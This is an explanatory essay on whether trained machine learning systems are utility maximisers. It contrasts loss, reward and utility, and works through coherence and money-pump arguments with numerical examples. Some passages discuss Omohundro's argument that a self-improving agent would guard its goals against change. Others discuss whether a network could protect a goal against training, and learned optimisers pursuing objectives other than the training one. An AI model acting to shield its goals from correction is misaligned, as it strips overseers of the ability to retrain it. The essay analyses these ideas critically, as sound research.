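# Are trained machine learning systems utility maximisers? Loss functions, intrinsic motivation and the attribution of goals

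## Loss, reward and utility are three different functions

In machine learning, developers set up a network with many adjustable numbers, choose a measure of its performance, and run an automatic procedure that changes the numbers to improve that measure, instead of writing the program's rules themselves. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and chatbots are all built with versions of this method. In economics and philosophy, a utility maximiser is an agent that ranks outcomes by a single number and picks the action that gives the highest number on average. Both descriptions involve something that raises or lowers a quantity, so people often infer that a trained system is a utility maximiser, with a fixed utility function behind everything it does.

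In a 2022 exchange on an internet forum, one participant asked why anyone assumes that an advanced AI would be a utility maximiser, given that the idea fits humans poorly and large organisations no better. Another replied that all existing machine learning systems already are utility maximisers, because neural networks learn by using a simple optimiser to minimise a loss function, evolutionary algorithms search for the best value of a fitness function, and nobody knows another way to build systems that learn. Someone then responded that gradient descent does optimise something during training, but that it was not obvious that calling the finished model a utility maximiser always helps people understand its behaviour in use.

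The answer is correct about how training works, but it conflates the training objective, the algorithm that improves the score on that objective, and the trained system that results.

### The objective, the algorithm and the trained system

A training objective is a rule for scoring a system's outputs. The most common form is a loss function, which gives worse outputs a higher number. A language model, for example, is a network that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

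The training algorithm is usually gradient descent. For each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η sets the step size. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. The trained system is the network with its final weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it.

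| | What it takes as input | When it runs | Whether the finished system has access to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The system's outputs, plus something to judge them by: the actual next word, a correct label, the result of a game | During training, after the outputs | Normally not |
| Training algorithm | The slope of the loss and the current weights | During training, after the loss | No: it changes the weights from outside |
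| Trained system | A situation: the text so far, an image, a board position | During training and in use | It is the finished system |

An engineer could delete the code for the loss after training, and the network would still produce the same outputs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) write in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the output of the learned algorithm no longer depends on the training objective once training ends, although the algorithm will tend to score well on that objective because training selected it for doing so.

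Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. They give the example of a bottle cap, which is not an optimiser because the human designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, while the cap itself does no searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, but an image classifier generally is not, even though gradient descent produced it. The definition concerns the algorithm that a system runs, so good results alone do not show that a system meets it.

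This weakens the forum answer but does not establish the opposite. A network could learn to run a planning search, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote their paper largely because they thought this possible and feared that the search's objective would differ from the training objective. Gradient descent might therefore find a utility maximiser, but we would have to examine the network to tell whether it has, because the existence of a loss function does not settle the question.

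### What a loss asks for

It also matters what a given loss is lowest for. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. The system reports a probability q for "yes" and 1 − q for "no". Under log loss, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the word that came, so the expected loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

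At q = 0.5 the expected loss is about 0.69 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). It falls to about 0.61 at q = 0.7, then rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. At q = 1, when the model is certain that the word is "yes", the expected loss is infinite because the word is sometimes "no". The minimum is at exactly q = 0.7, where the slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero.

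Lowering this loss therefore means matching frequencies, not picking the best word or even the likeliest. A program that had to name the right word as often as possible would say "yes" every time and be right 70 per cent of the time. A program that reports probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then draws its word at random from them, is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), yet its reports have the lowest possible loss.

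The remaining 0.61 is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the next word is. Levine shows that a language model's average loss is always the sum of the entropy of human writing and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can push the divergence towards zero but cannot change the entropy. In the example, reporting 0.9 adds a divergence of about 0.15.

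Statisticians call a loss strictly proper when only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Designers who care more about some errors than others can weight the loss accordingly. If they double the penalty whenever the word is "no", the lowest-loss report moves from 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.54 and 0.46. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a paper on prediction models trained with such weighted losses, writes the designers' weights as a utility function. It distinguishes a model's actual objective, which that function summarises, from its behavioural objective, a utility function that an observer estimates from the model's predictions. In the example, the designers' valuation skews the finished system's forecast. An observer who knew the true frequencies could infer the valuation from the forecast, but it does not follow that the network contains the valuation in any other form.

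A defender of the forum answer can reply that negative loss is a utility, and that the trained network behaves as though it were maximising it. This is roughly true on the training data, but it is a much weaker claim than the one people usually have in mind, because negative loss measures the accuracy of a forecast and does not rank states of the world that the system might bring about.

### Reward, return and policy

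The inference looks stronger for reinforcement learning, where a system acts and a number called the reward follows each action. Training uses these rewards to make some actions more likely and others less so. The rule by which the system acts is its policy: for every situation, the policy gives a probability to each available action, and nowadays a neural network usually computes it. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, and designers generally discount the later ones. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) writes it as

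g = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. The usual aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over everything that might happen when the system follows it.

Reward and loss are different quantities even in reinforcement learning. Reward comes from a judgement about what happened in the environment, and developers must turn it into a loss to use gradient descent. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives one standard method, which is to multiply the logarithm of the probability of the action taken by the return that followed, then flip the sign.

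Many algorithms also train a value function, which estimates the expected return from each situation. It has its own loss, the squared difference between the estimate and a target built from the next reward and the next estimate. *One Model for All* (2026) points out that a low value loss does not ensure that the policy earns much reward. For example, if a chess player loses every game, a network that correctly predicts those losses has a value loss of zero.

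The finished policy has no access to the reward in the usual design, though it can in others. The forum post *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* describes how the model acts through a number of episodes, a reward function scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make the well-scored actions more likely. The reward is never an input to the network. The post recommends thinking of reward as a means of selecting parameters, rather than as a biscuit that a dog learns to sit for.

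That description of the mechanics is sound, with two qualifications. First, a commenter on the post notes that designers could feed the reward value into the model, though they usually do not. Second, a trained system may have a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. De Font Reaulx, in slides on how minds and machines represent value, says that a reinforcement learning agent typically uses such a representation to decide what to do. Some finished systems do choose actions by consulting a value function, while in others it only guides training. The post's further conclusion, that no learned goal will ever be "get more reward", is less secure than its account of the mechanics, since a network can learn to represent things it was never given as input.

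### Utility, and what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes

A utility function represents an agent's preferences over outcomes, and over gambles on those outcomes, by assigning a number to each outcome. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An expected utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility, or behaves as if it did.

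The standard argument for describing agents in this way goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s derived utility from preferences. They began with an agent's preferences between lotteries, that is, between options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and laid down four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

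- Completeness. Between any two options the agent prefers one, or is indifferent. It may like the apple and the banana equally, but it may not have no view on the matter.
- Transitivity. If it prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, it prefers the apple to the chocolate. Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence. If it prefers the apple to the banana, it also prefers a coin flip for apple or chocolate to a flip of the same coin for banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
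- Continuity. If the banana ranks between the other two, some weighting of the coin makes the agent indifferent between a banana for certain and a flip for apple or chocolate.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The break-even coin determines the utilities. Suppose the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If the agent is indifferent between the banana and a coin that yields the apple with probability 0.6 and otherwise the chocolate, the banana has a utility of 0.6. The scale is arbitrary, as with temperature, so doubling every utility and adding ten gives a function that represents the same preferences.

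The theorem does not require these numbers to exist inside the agent. Levine accordingly says that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves *as if* it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make a similar point about Leonard Savage's related theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices. The derived functions need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and another formula might fit the same choices and describe the agent's psychology better.

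On the other side, the same note adds that where the expected utility formula fits an agent's choices, inference to the best explanation seems to favour taking it as a description of what the agent really believes and wants. How far this applies to a neural network depends on what other explanations of its choices are available, and a theorem about preferences cannot settle that question.

The forum answer also relies on the theorem's assumption that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over lotteries. Gradient descent on a loss does not ensure that the resulting network has preferences with these properties, or any preferences over lotteries at all. There may be other reasons to expect them. For instance, a trader could drain money from an agent whose preferences run in a circle. But such arguments are about competition and exploitation, and they don't follow from the fact that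 training minimises a loss.

Some work in reinforcement learning does connect utility with reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues asked what would have to be true of a set of goals for this to hold. They assign utility to whole sequences of observations and actions, called histories. Given the four axioms, one can define the reward for each step as the change in utility when that step is added to the history so far. But this reward may depend on the entire history, whereas an ordinary reward function depends only on the latest step.

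Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to get an ordinary reward for each step. Without discounting, the axiom requires that when two histories are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which one has an extra step added at the start, even if it greatly prefers one history to the other. If preferences satisfy all five axioms, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

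The five axioms exclude some goals that people seem to have. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that completeness rules out treating happiness and justice as incomparable, and that independence rules out some kinds of sensitivity to risk. They credit the hypothesis with much of the field's success and do not reject it, but they ask researchers to remain open to other ways of describing goals.

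Even when preferences satisfy the axioms, it matters whose preferences they are. Bowling and colleagues separately treat the case where a designer has the goals and a different agent does the learning, which is the usual situation in practice. In that case, their theorem shows when a reward function can express the designer's goals, but it doesn't establish what goals the trained system has, if any. Levine warns that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its effective utility function once it is in use.

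### Three views and the questions that divide them

Extrinsic reward is given for achieving something in the environment specified by a designer or task, such as winning a game. Intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, predictions or options. For example, a curious agent earns reward for encountering what it failed to predict. Designers often add the two, and *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (2021) writes the sum as r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where β weights the intrinsic reward.

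Some researchers hold that trained systems are utility maximisers, or will tend to become so as they grow more capable, because training and competition both favour the consistent pursuit of a goal. Others reply that training makes some behaviours more likely and others less likely, and that a utility function fitted to the resulting behaviour may explain very little about it. A third group works with systems that generate their own rewards or have no task reward, and describes them as intrinsically motivated by curiosity, by keeping options open, or by occupying as many possible paths as they can.

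The disagreement comes down to four questions. Is intrinsic motivation different from maximising utility, or is it maximising utility with an unusual utility function? Do language models' choices fit a utility function, and if so, does that function guide what the models do or only summarise it? Do trained systems come to pursue reward itself? And what would justify saying that a system has a goal: its behaviour, its training, or something found in its internal workings?

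## The case that trained systems are or become utility maximisers

Four arguments support the view that trained systems are utility maximisers or will become so. The first is that an agent with inconsistent preferences gives up things it values and gets nothing in return. The second is that competition, training and self-repair remove such inconsistencies. The third is that reinforcement learning is designed to maximise expected return, and the fourth is that any loss is a utility with its sign reversed. The first two are predictions about very capable systems, whereas the last two, if they worked, would apply to networks that developers already train.

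### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays $1 whenever it can swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, then A for B plus $1. The agent then has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. No utility function represents these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

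In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) generalised from cases like this. He argued that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise it can lose resources without gaining anything it values in return.

An agent can make such losses without meeting a cunning trader. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another strategy, not trading at all, would have left her with more apples and just as many oranges. He claims that whenever no consistent set of relative values could explain an agent's trades, some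 rearrangement of those trades would have left it with more of one thing and no less of anything else. An agent that never wastes anything therefore looks as if it has a utility function.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that anyone has proved the general claim. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem derive a utility function from axioms, without reference to losses. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

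Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. He argues that even an agent that has to choose can violate this axiom, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

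A money pump can also exploit agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again. It now has the egg without the dollar, which it likes less than what it started with.

Thornley points out that the agent's preferences don't force it to make the second swap. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Since it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

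Thornley also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which offers are coming and reasons backwards from them. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. The policy could make it act against its preferences only if B was worse than A, so that it had to take C, and it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have moved on.

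In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson counts a money pump as successful only if the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. Thornley observes that Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. If the money-pump argument for completeness fails, those arguments do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

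In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. In the egg and album example, an observer who sees the agent give up the egg and dollar for the album, then refuse the egg alone, can describe it as valuing the album at least as much as the egg and dollar. But if the same agent had started with the album, it might have swapped it for the egg alone, and the observer would then have to rank the egg alone at least as high as the album. A utility function over these three items can fit either run, but not both.

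Bales accepts the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence for the sake of argument, but still rejects the conclusion. His first objection is that an agent can violate continuity without incurring a guaranteed loss. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but refuse any chance of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, and also to remove a 0.01 per cent risk. This may be odd, but the agent gets a reduction in risk for its penny. Bales suggests that an AI designed to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

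He also doubts that a capable AI would avoid every possible money pump. An inconsistency does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Consistency also gives little protection against most of the ways people take advantage of one another. Fraudsters who supply false information and investors who know more about the market can both profit at the expense of an agent that satisfies every axiom. Full consistency would also require calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world, which is computationally intractable.

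Yudkowsky anticipated the point about computation, replying that if a powerful AI goes round in circles only where avoiding them is too hard to compute, humans won't notice the circles either, so it may still make sense for them to treat the AI as coherent. Bales accepts a weaker version of the argument, that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is plausible, but it describes only a tendency, whose strength depends on where the pressure comes from.

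### Competition and self-repair

Omohundro's lecture describes three pressures on agents to become more rational. In markets, other agents profit from finding an agent's inconsistencies, and in evolution, competing species do the same. These two pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. The third arises when a system can examine and change its own design. Such a system would consider every possible weakness and have a reason to remove each one, unless the repair took too many resources. Omohundro concludes that it would come ever closer to the rational agent of economic theory.

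*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is the tendency of a self-improving system to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function. Omohundro's reason is that a system that plans to rewrite itself has to make sure its future versions will pursue its present goals, and it can do this more reliably if it states those goals explicitly.

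By the same reasoning, an agent would protect its utility function from change. Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. This change would be a disaster by the agent's original standards, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it.

He allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function is zero. It might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or an agent might gain by adding a taste for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and showing this to its opponents to deter attacks.

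Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes three ways an AI could come under pressure to become more coherent: it may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may reform it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. Some strange preference could make these choices consistent, but if the assistant in fact favours good memberships and low prices, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, then the assistant, its makers and its user all have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

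Grace also guesses that, under such corrections, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. If so, the corrections make the agent less wasteful, which generally makes it better at pursuing whatever goals it already had.

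Successful organisations are evidence against a strong version of this argument. Company boards face fierce competition, yet Bales notes that many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can be consistent while the board's preferences are circular. Presumably this seldom does much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Bales also cites findings that many nonhuman animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. This may be because a more intelligent agent has finer-grained preferences about a more detailed world, and therefore more opportunities to be inconsistent.

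A defender could reply that an AI, unlike boards and animals, might be able to edit its own preferences. But self-repair is less straightforward than Omohundro suggests. Bales considers an AI with circular preferences that trains a successor. To make the successor consistent, the AI must leave out one of its own preferences, such as its preference for C over A. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, although A is worse by the original AI's standards. An agent with circular preferences may therefore have no clear reason to want any particular repair, and Grace leaves open whether an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards.

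Self-repair also requires that a goal is already present. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) begins with a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players, and works out what else such a robot would tend to do. Because this approach assumes a utility function, it can't show that training produces a utility maximiser, though it may be a sound way to study them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* limits the arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. A network with only tendencies to respond in certain ways may have no goal to guide self-repair.

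An ordinary network doesn't rewrite its own weights, either. Gradient descent changes them from outside, and it tends to remove an inconsistency that raises the loss, but there is no such pressure if no training example exposes the inconsistency. A network could therefore trade consistently in the kinds of market it was trained on and still be exploited by an unfamiliar kind of money pump. Bales makes the related suggestion that a trained system may approximate an expected utility maximiser mainly in environments that resemble its training.

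Training also corrects different things than self-repair would. Grace describes an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays. This preference is coherent, so the AI has no reason of its own to change it. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to retrain it. Pressure from makers and users pushes a system towards agreement with them, which sometimes makes it more coherent and sometimes replaces one coherent preference with another.

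The drive to protect a utility function has the same difficulty. A network in training has no direct control over its weights, so it could try to protect a goal only through its outputs, which the training algorithm scores. That is conceivable, but the network would need a goal and an understanding of its training, and the selection argument does not explain how it would get either.

Grace replies that coherence can matter without being inevitable. She argues that where a system has something like preferences, pressure towards coherence makes some behaviour more likely. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. The strong version of the selection argument becomes more relevant when AI systems help to design their successors, because their preferences could then influence which behaviour training rewards. Even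 then, Bales's point about circular preferences limits what the systems would want to fix.

### Reward as the aim of the design

Reinforcement learning is meant to produce the highest expected return, so it looks like a way to build utility maximisers on purpose. If Sutton's reward hypothesis is right, developers can also express any goal as a reward.

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food, for instance, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and stop other squirrels from stealing them. On this view, developers don't need a separate objective for each ability, because every ability helps to maximise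 the same reward.

The proposal faces a difficulty because reward functions that depend only on the current state and action cannot capture every task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They found tasks of each kind that no such reward function can capture.

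For example, suppose a cleaning robot passes two junctions on every circuit of a building. Its designer doesn't mind which way it turns, as long as it turns the same way at both. The robot's state records only which junction it has reached. If a reward function gives "always left" and "always right" the same return, and no policy does better, then turning left and turning right must be equally good at each junction. So turning left at the first and right at the second is just as good as either, although the designer wanted to rule that out.

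The designer can solve the problem by including the robot's last turn in its state and rewarding the robot for repeating it. This fits Bowling and colleagues' finding that a reward may have to depend on the entire history. The reward hypothesis therefore holds if states contain enough memory, but it becomes a claim about what reward someone could write down and predicts less about the systems that developers build with ordinary rewards.

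In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) take the more general approach of assigning a utility to each possible history of interaction. They work with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI weighs a vast range of hypotheses about its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. Wyeth and Hutter replace the return with other utility functions, including those of agents that seek surprise instead of reward. This requires them to consider what a history is worth if it ends early, for example because the agent dies.

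One of their examples also brings out a difference between reward and utility. At each step an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has an even chance of ending the interaction before its reward arrives. The rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth

1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1.

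Always taking the risk is worth less, because the chance of surviving also halves at each step:

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe action gives −2 and the risky action gives −1. Playing safe is then worth −2, and taking the risk is worth −1/3. The ranking has reversed because the agent avoids future penalties when the interaction ends. Subtracting 3 from the utility of every complete history would not have changed the ranking. A designer who sets rewards therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how bad it is for the agent to stop.

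A further objection is that a trained policy need not share its designer's goal. AIXI is a maximiser by design, because it is defined to calculate expected return and act on the result. In a trained network, however, the training algorithm does the calculation that raises the return. *Reward is enough* could be right about which abilities emerge from maximising reward and still leave open what a system with those abilities is trying to achieve.

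Successful training produces policies with a high return, so we can often predict such a policy's behaviour well in the environment where it learned by assuming that it maximises reward. For example, someone who knows nothing about a strong chess program's weights can still expect it to find winning moves. The prediction is less reliable in a new environment, because several different goals might have led to the same behaviour during training.

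### Loss as utility with a minus sign

Wyeth and Hutter note that leading AI systems are now trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. The design argument hardly applies to a network trained only to predict, but a simpler argument seems to. The forum post *Why doesn't the presence of log-loss for probabilistic models (e.g. sequence prediction)* states that loss functions are utility functions multiplied by minus one. It concludes that every capable model must value truth to some extent, since accurate prediction is part of its utility, and that this gives it something in common with human values.

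Log loss and a utility function over outcomes are functions of different things, even if the loss is multiplied by minus one to give a quantity to maximise. In training, the text is fixed and the network's probabilities vary, so the loss compares one set of probabilities with another, given the word that actually came next. A utility function in the usual sense compares outcomes, giving one number to a world in which the next word is "yes" and another to a world in which it is "no".

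Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a more careful version of the argument that does compare outcomes. They model an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, such as all the tokens in a language model's vocabulary. The agent's "epistemic utility" for an outcome o is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to o:

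U(o) = log P(o).

They justify this choice by noting that training a language model maximises the log probability of its training text. They also draw on active inference, a theory in which an agent's predictions express what it aims to bring about. On this reading, a model that often predicts a certain outcome favours that outcome.

The model in the earlier example gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, so its epistemic utilities are about −0.36 for "yes" and −1.20 for "no". If it draws its next word at random from these probabilities, its expected utility is about −0.61. Always saying "yes" would raise that to about −0.36, so a maximiser of epistemic utility would always say "yes". When the model draws at random, it says "no" 30 per cent of the time, so it is not maximising the utility that the definition gives it.

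The same feature appears when Lee and colleagues combine several agents into one to study a network as a coalition of competing tendencies. The combined distribution multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. With equal weights, the combination gives "yes" a probability of about 0.79. The second member's expected utility rises from −0.67 to −0.60, because "yes", its more probable word, comes up more often than under its own distribution. The first member's expected utility falls from −0.33 to −0.58.

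Lee and colleagues prove that with only two possible outcomes, combining two members that disagree can never make one better off without making the other worse off. With three or more outcomes, suitable distributions can make every member strictly better off. If the combination instead takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities, no member can gain without another losing, however many outcomes there are.

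These theorems hold whether or not anything inside a network corresponds to the members. Lee and colleagues use them to analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which encouraging a benevolent persona in a language model also brings out a hostile counterpart. In their model, drawing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the benevolent one. Experiments confirming predictions like this would be a reason to use log probability as a utility. The training objective alone is a weaker reason, since any positive probability distribution has a logarithm, including one that describes the weather.

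A system that ranks tokens does not necessarily rank states of the world. A system that wanted a low loss on future text would prefer text that it could predict easily, such as one word repeated forever, and if its outputs influenced what people wrote, it would try to make their writing more monotonous. Training on a fixed collection of text does not reward this, because the collection stays the same whatever the network predicts.

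A system trained on a score for its outputs would have a preference about the world only if it represented what those outputs might cause and chose between them on that basis. Learning to predict human writing may well teach a network a lot about consequences, since people write about them constantly. But a network can use that knowledge to predict what a character in a story would do next without preferring one ending over another.

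Developers can also score an output by what it achieves, for example by whether a piece of code passes its tests. This rewards effects on the world, at least within the training environment. But the score is then a reward, and we still have to ask, as with any other system trained by reinforcement learning, whether the finished network pursues it.

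## The case that training shapes behaviour without giving a system a utility function

A system can be optimised for something without pursuing it. *Utility ≠ Reward*, a 2019 essay by one of Hubinger's co-authors, contrasts humans with the bottle cap, which doesn't optimise for anything. Humans do pursue goals, and evolution selected them to be good at reproducing, but few of them care about replication for its own sake. If they did, far more people would donate sperm or eggs.

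The essay applies this to an imaginary agent whose developers reward it for reaching the exit of a maze, which is always a red door. The developers then freeze the agent's weights and put it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent might still find the exits, or it might twitch and walk into walls. It might also go efficiently to the red objects, in which case an observer might be tempted to say that its objective was red things, although every reward in training came from reaching a door.

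The essay uses "utility" loosely to mean whatever a system pursues, and it does not claim that reinforcement learning produces expected utility maximisers. This leaves two possibilities that are easy to confuse. A trained system might have a utility function that differs from its reward, or it might have no meaningful utility function, only behaviours that training strengthened in particular situations. If an agent sought out red objects in every maze, that would be evidence that it had a goal other than the intended one.

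### The analogy with evolution

Evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced animals with many separate drives, such as hunger, fear and attachment to offspring. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests why selection for one thing might produce a desire for others. A proxy such as "eat rich food" can be simpler to pursue than "maximise fitness", and it gives feedback more often. An animal knows within minutes whether it has eaten, but its descendants may still be increasing in number long after its death.

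In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner uses the analogy with evolution to argue that selecting for X doesn't always produce something that pursues X. If it did, humans would pursue genetic fitness, and they don't. One counterexample is enough to refute the general rule, but it doesn't show what usually happens, and the analogy is a fairly weak basis for predictions about neural networks.

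One weakness of comparing training to evolution is that evolution selects genomes, which influence how a brain grows and learns, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that compute a network's actions. Gradient descent may therefore control behaviour more finely. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not favour individuals who aimed at it, but a language model may have learned a great deal about machine learning before anyone trains it with rewards.

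People also learn many of their wants within a lifetime, from rewards that the brain generates. In the discussion below Turner's essay, the researcher Steve Byrnes notes that these rewards concern things like hunger, sex and friendship, not genetic fitness. This suggests comparing a network in training with a growing person instead of an evolving species. Turner does so when he argues that people who learn to care about dogs don't then abandon them for pure pleasure. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, finds this comparison weak as well. He thinks human brains do a lot besides searching for behaviour that brings high reward, and he doubts that reward learning explains the fear of death or the wish for one's children to succeed. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks rewards within a lifetime have an outsized influence on people's goals. Because the neuroscience is unsettled, the mechanics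 of training are a better guide to what happens in a network.

### What a single update does

REINFORCE and PPO, two common algorithms for reinforcement learning, belong to a family called policy gradients. After the system has acted, such an algorithm changes the weights by

Δθ = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a|s).

Here θ is the weights, α is the step size, and G is the return that followed the action. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the return that the policy gets on average from that situation. The last factor is the direction in which the weights have to move to make action a more probable in situation s. If the return beats the baseline, the algorithm moves the weights in that direction. If the return falls short, it moves them the other way. (PPO also limits how far an update can change the policy.)

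Consider the smallest possible policy, with one situation, two actions and an adjustable score for each action. The probability of action A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. Suppose the policy draws A. The gradient of the log probability is then 0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for B's. With a step size of 1, no baseline and a reward of 1, A's score rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5. The gap between them is 1, which gives A a probability of 0.73. A reward of 2 doubles the gap and gives A a probability of 0.88. A reward of 0 multiplies the change by zero, so A stays at 0.50.

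| Reward after A | New probability of A, no baseline | New probability of A, baseline of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

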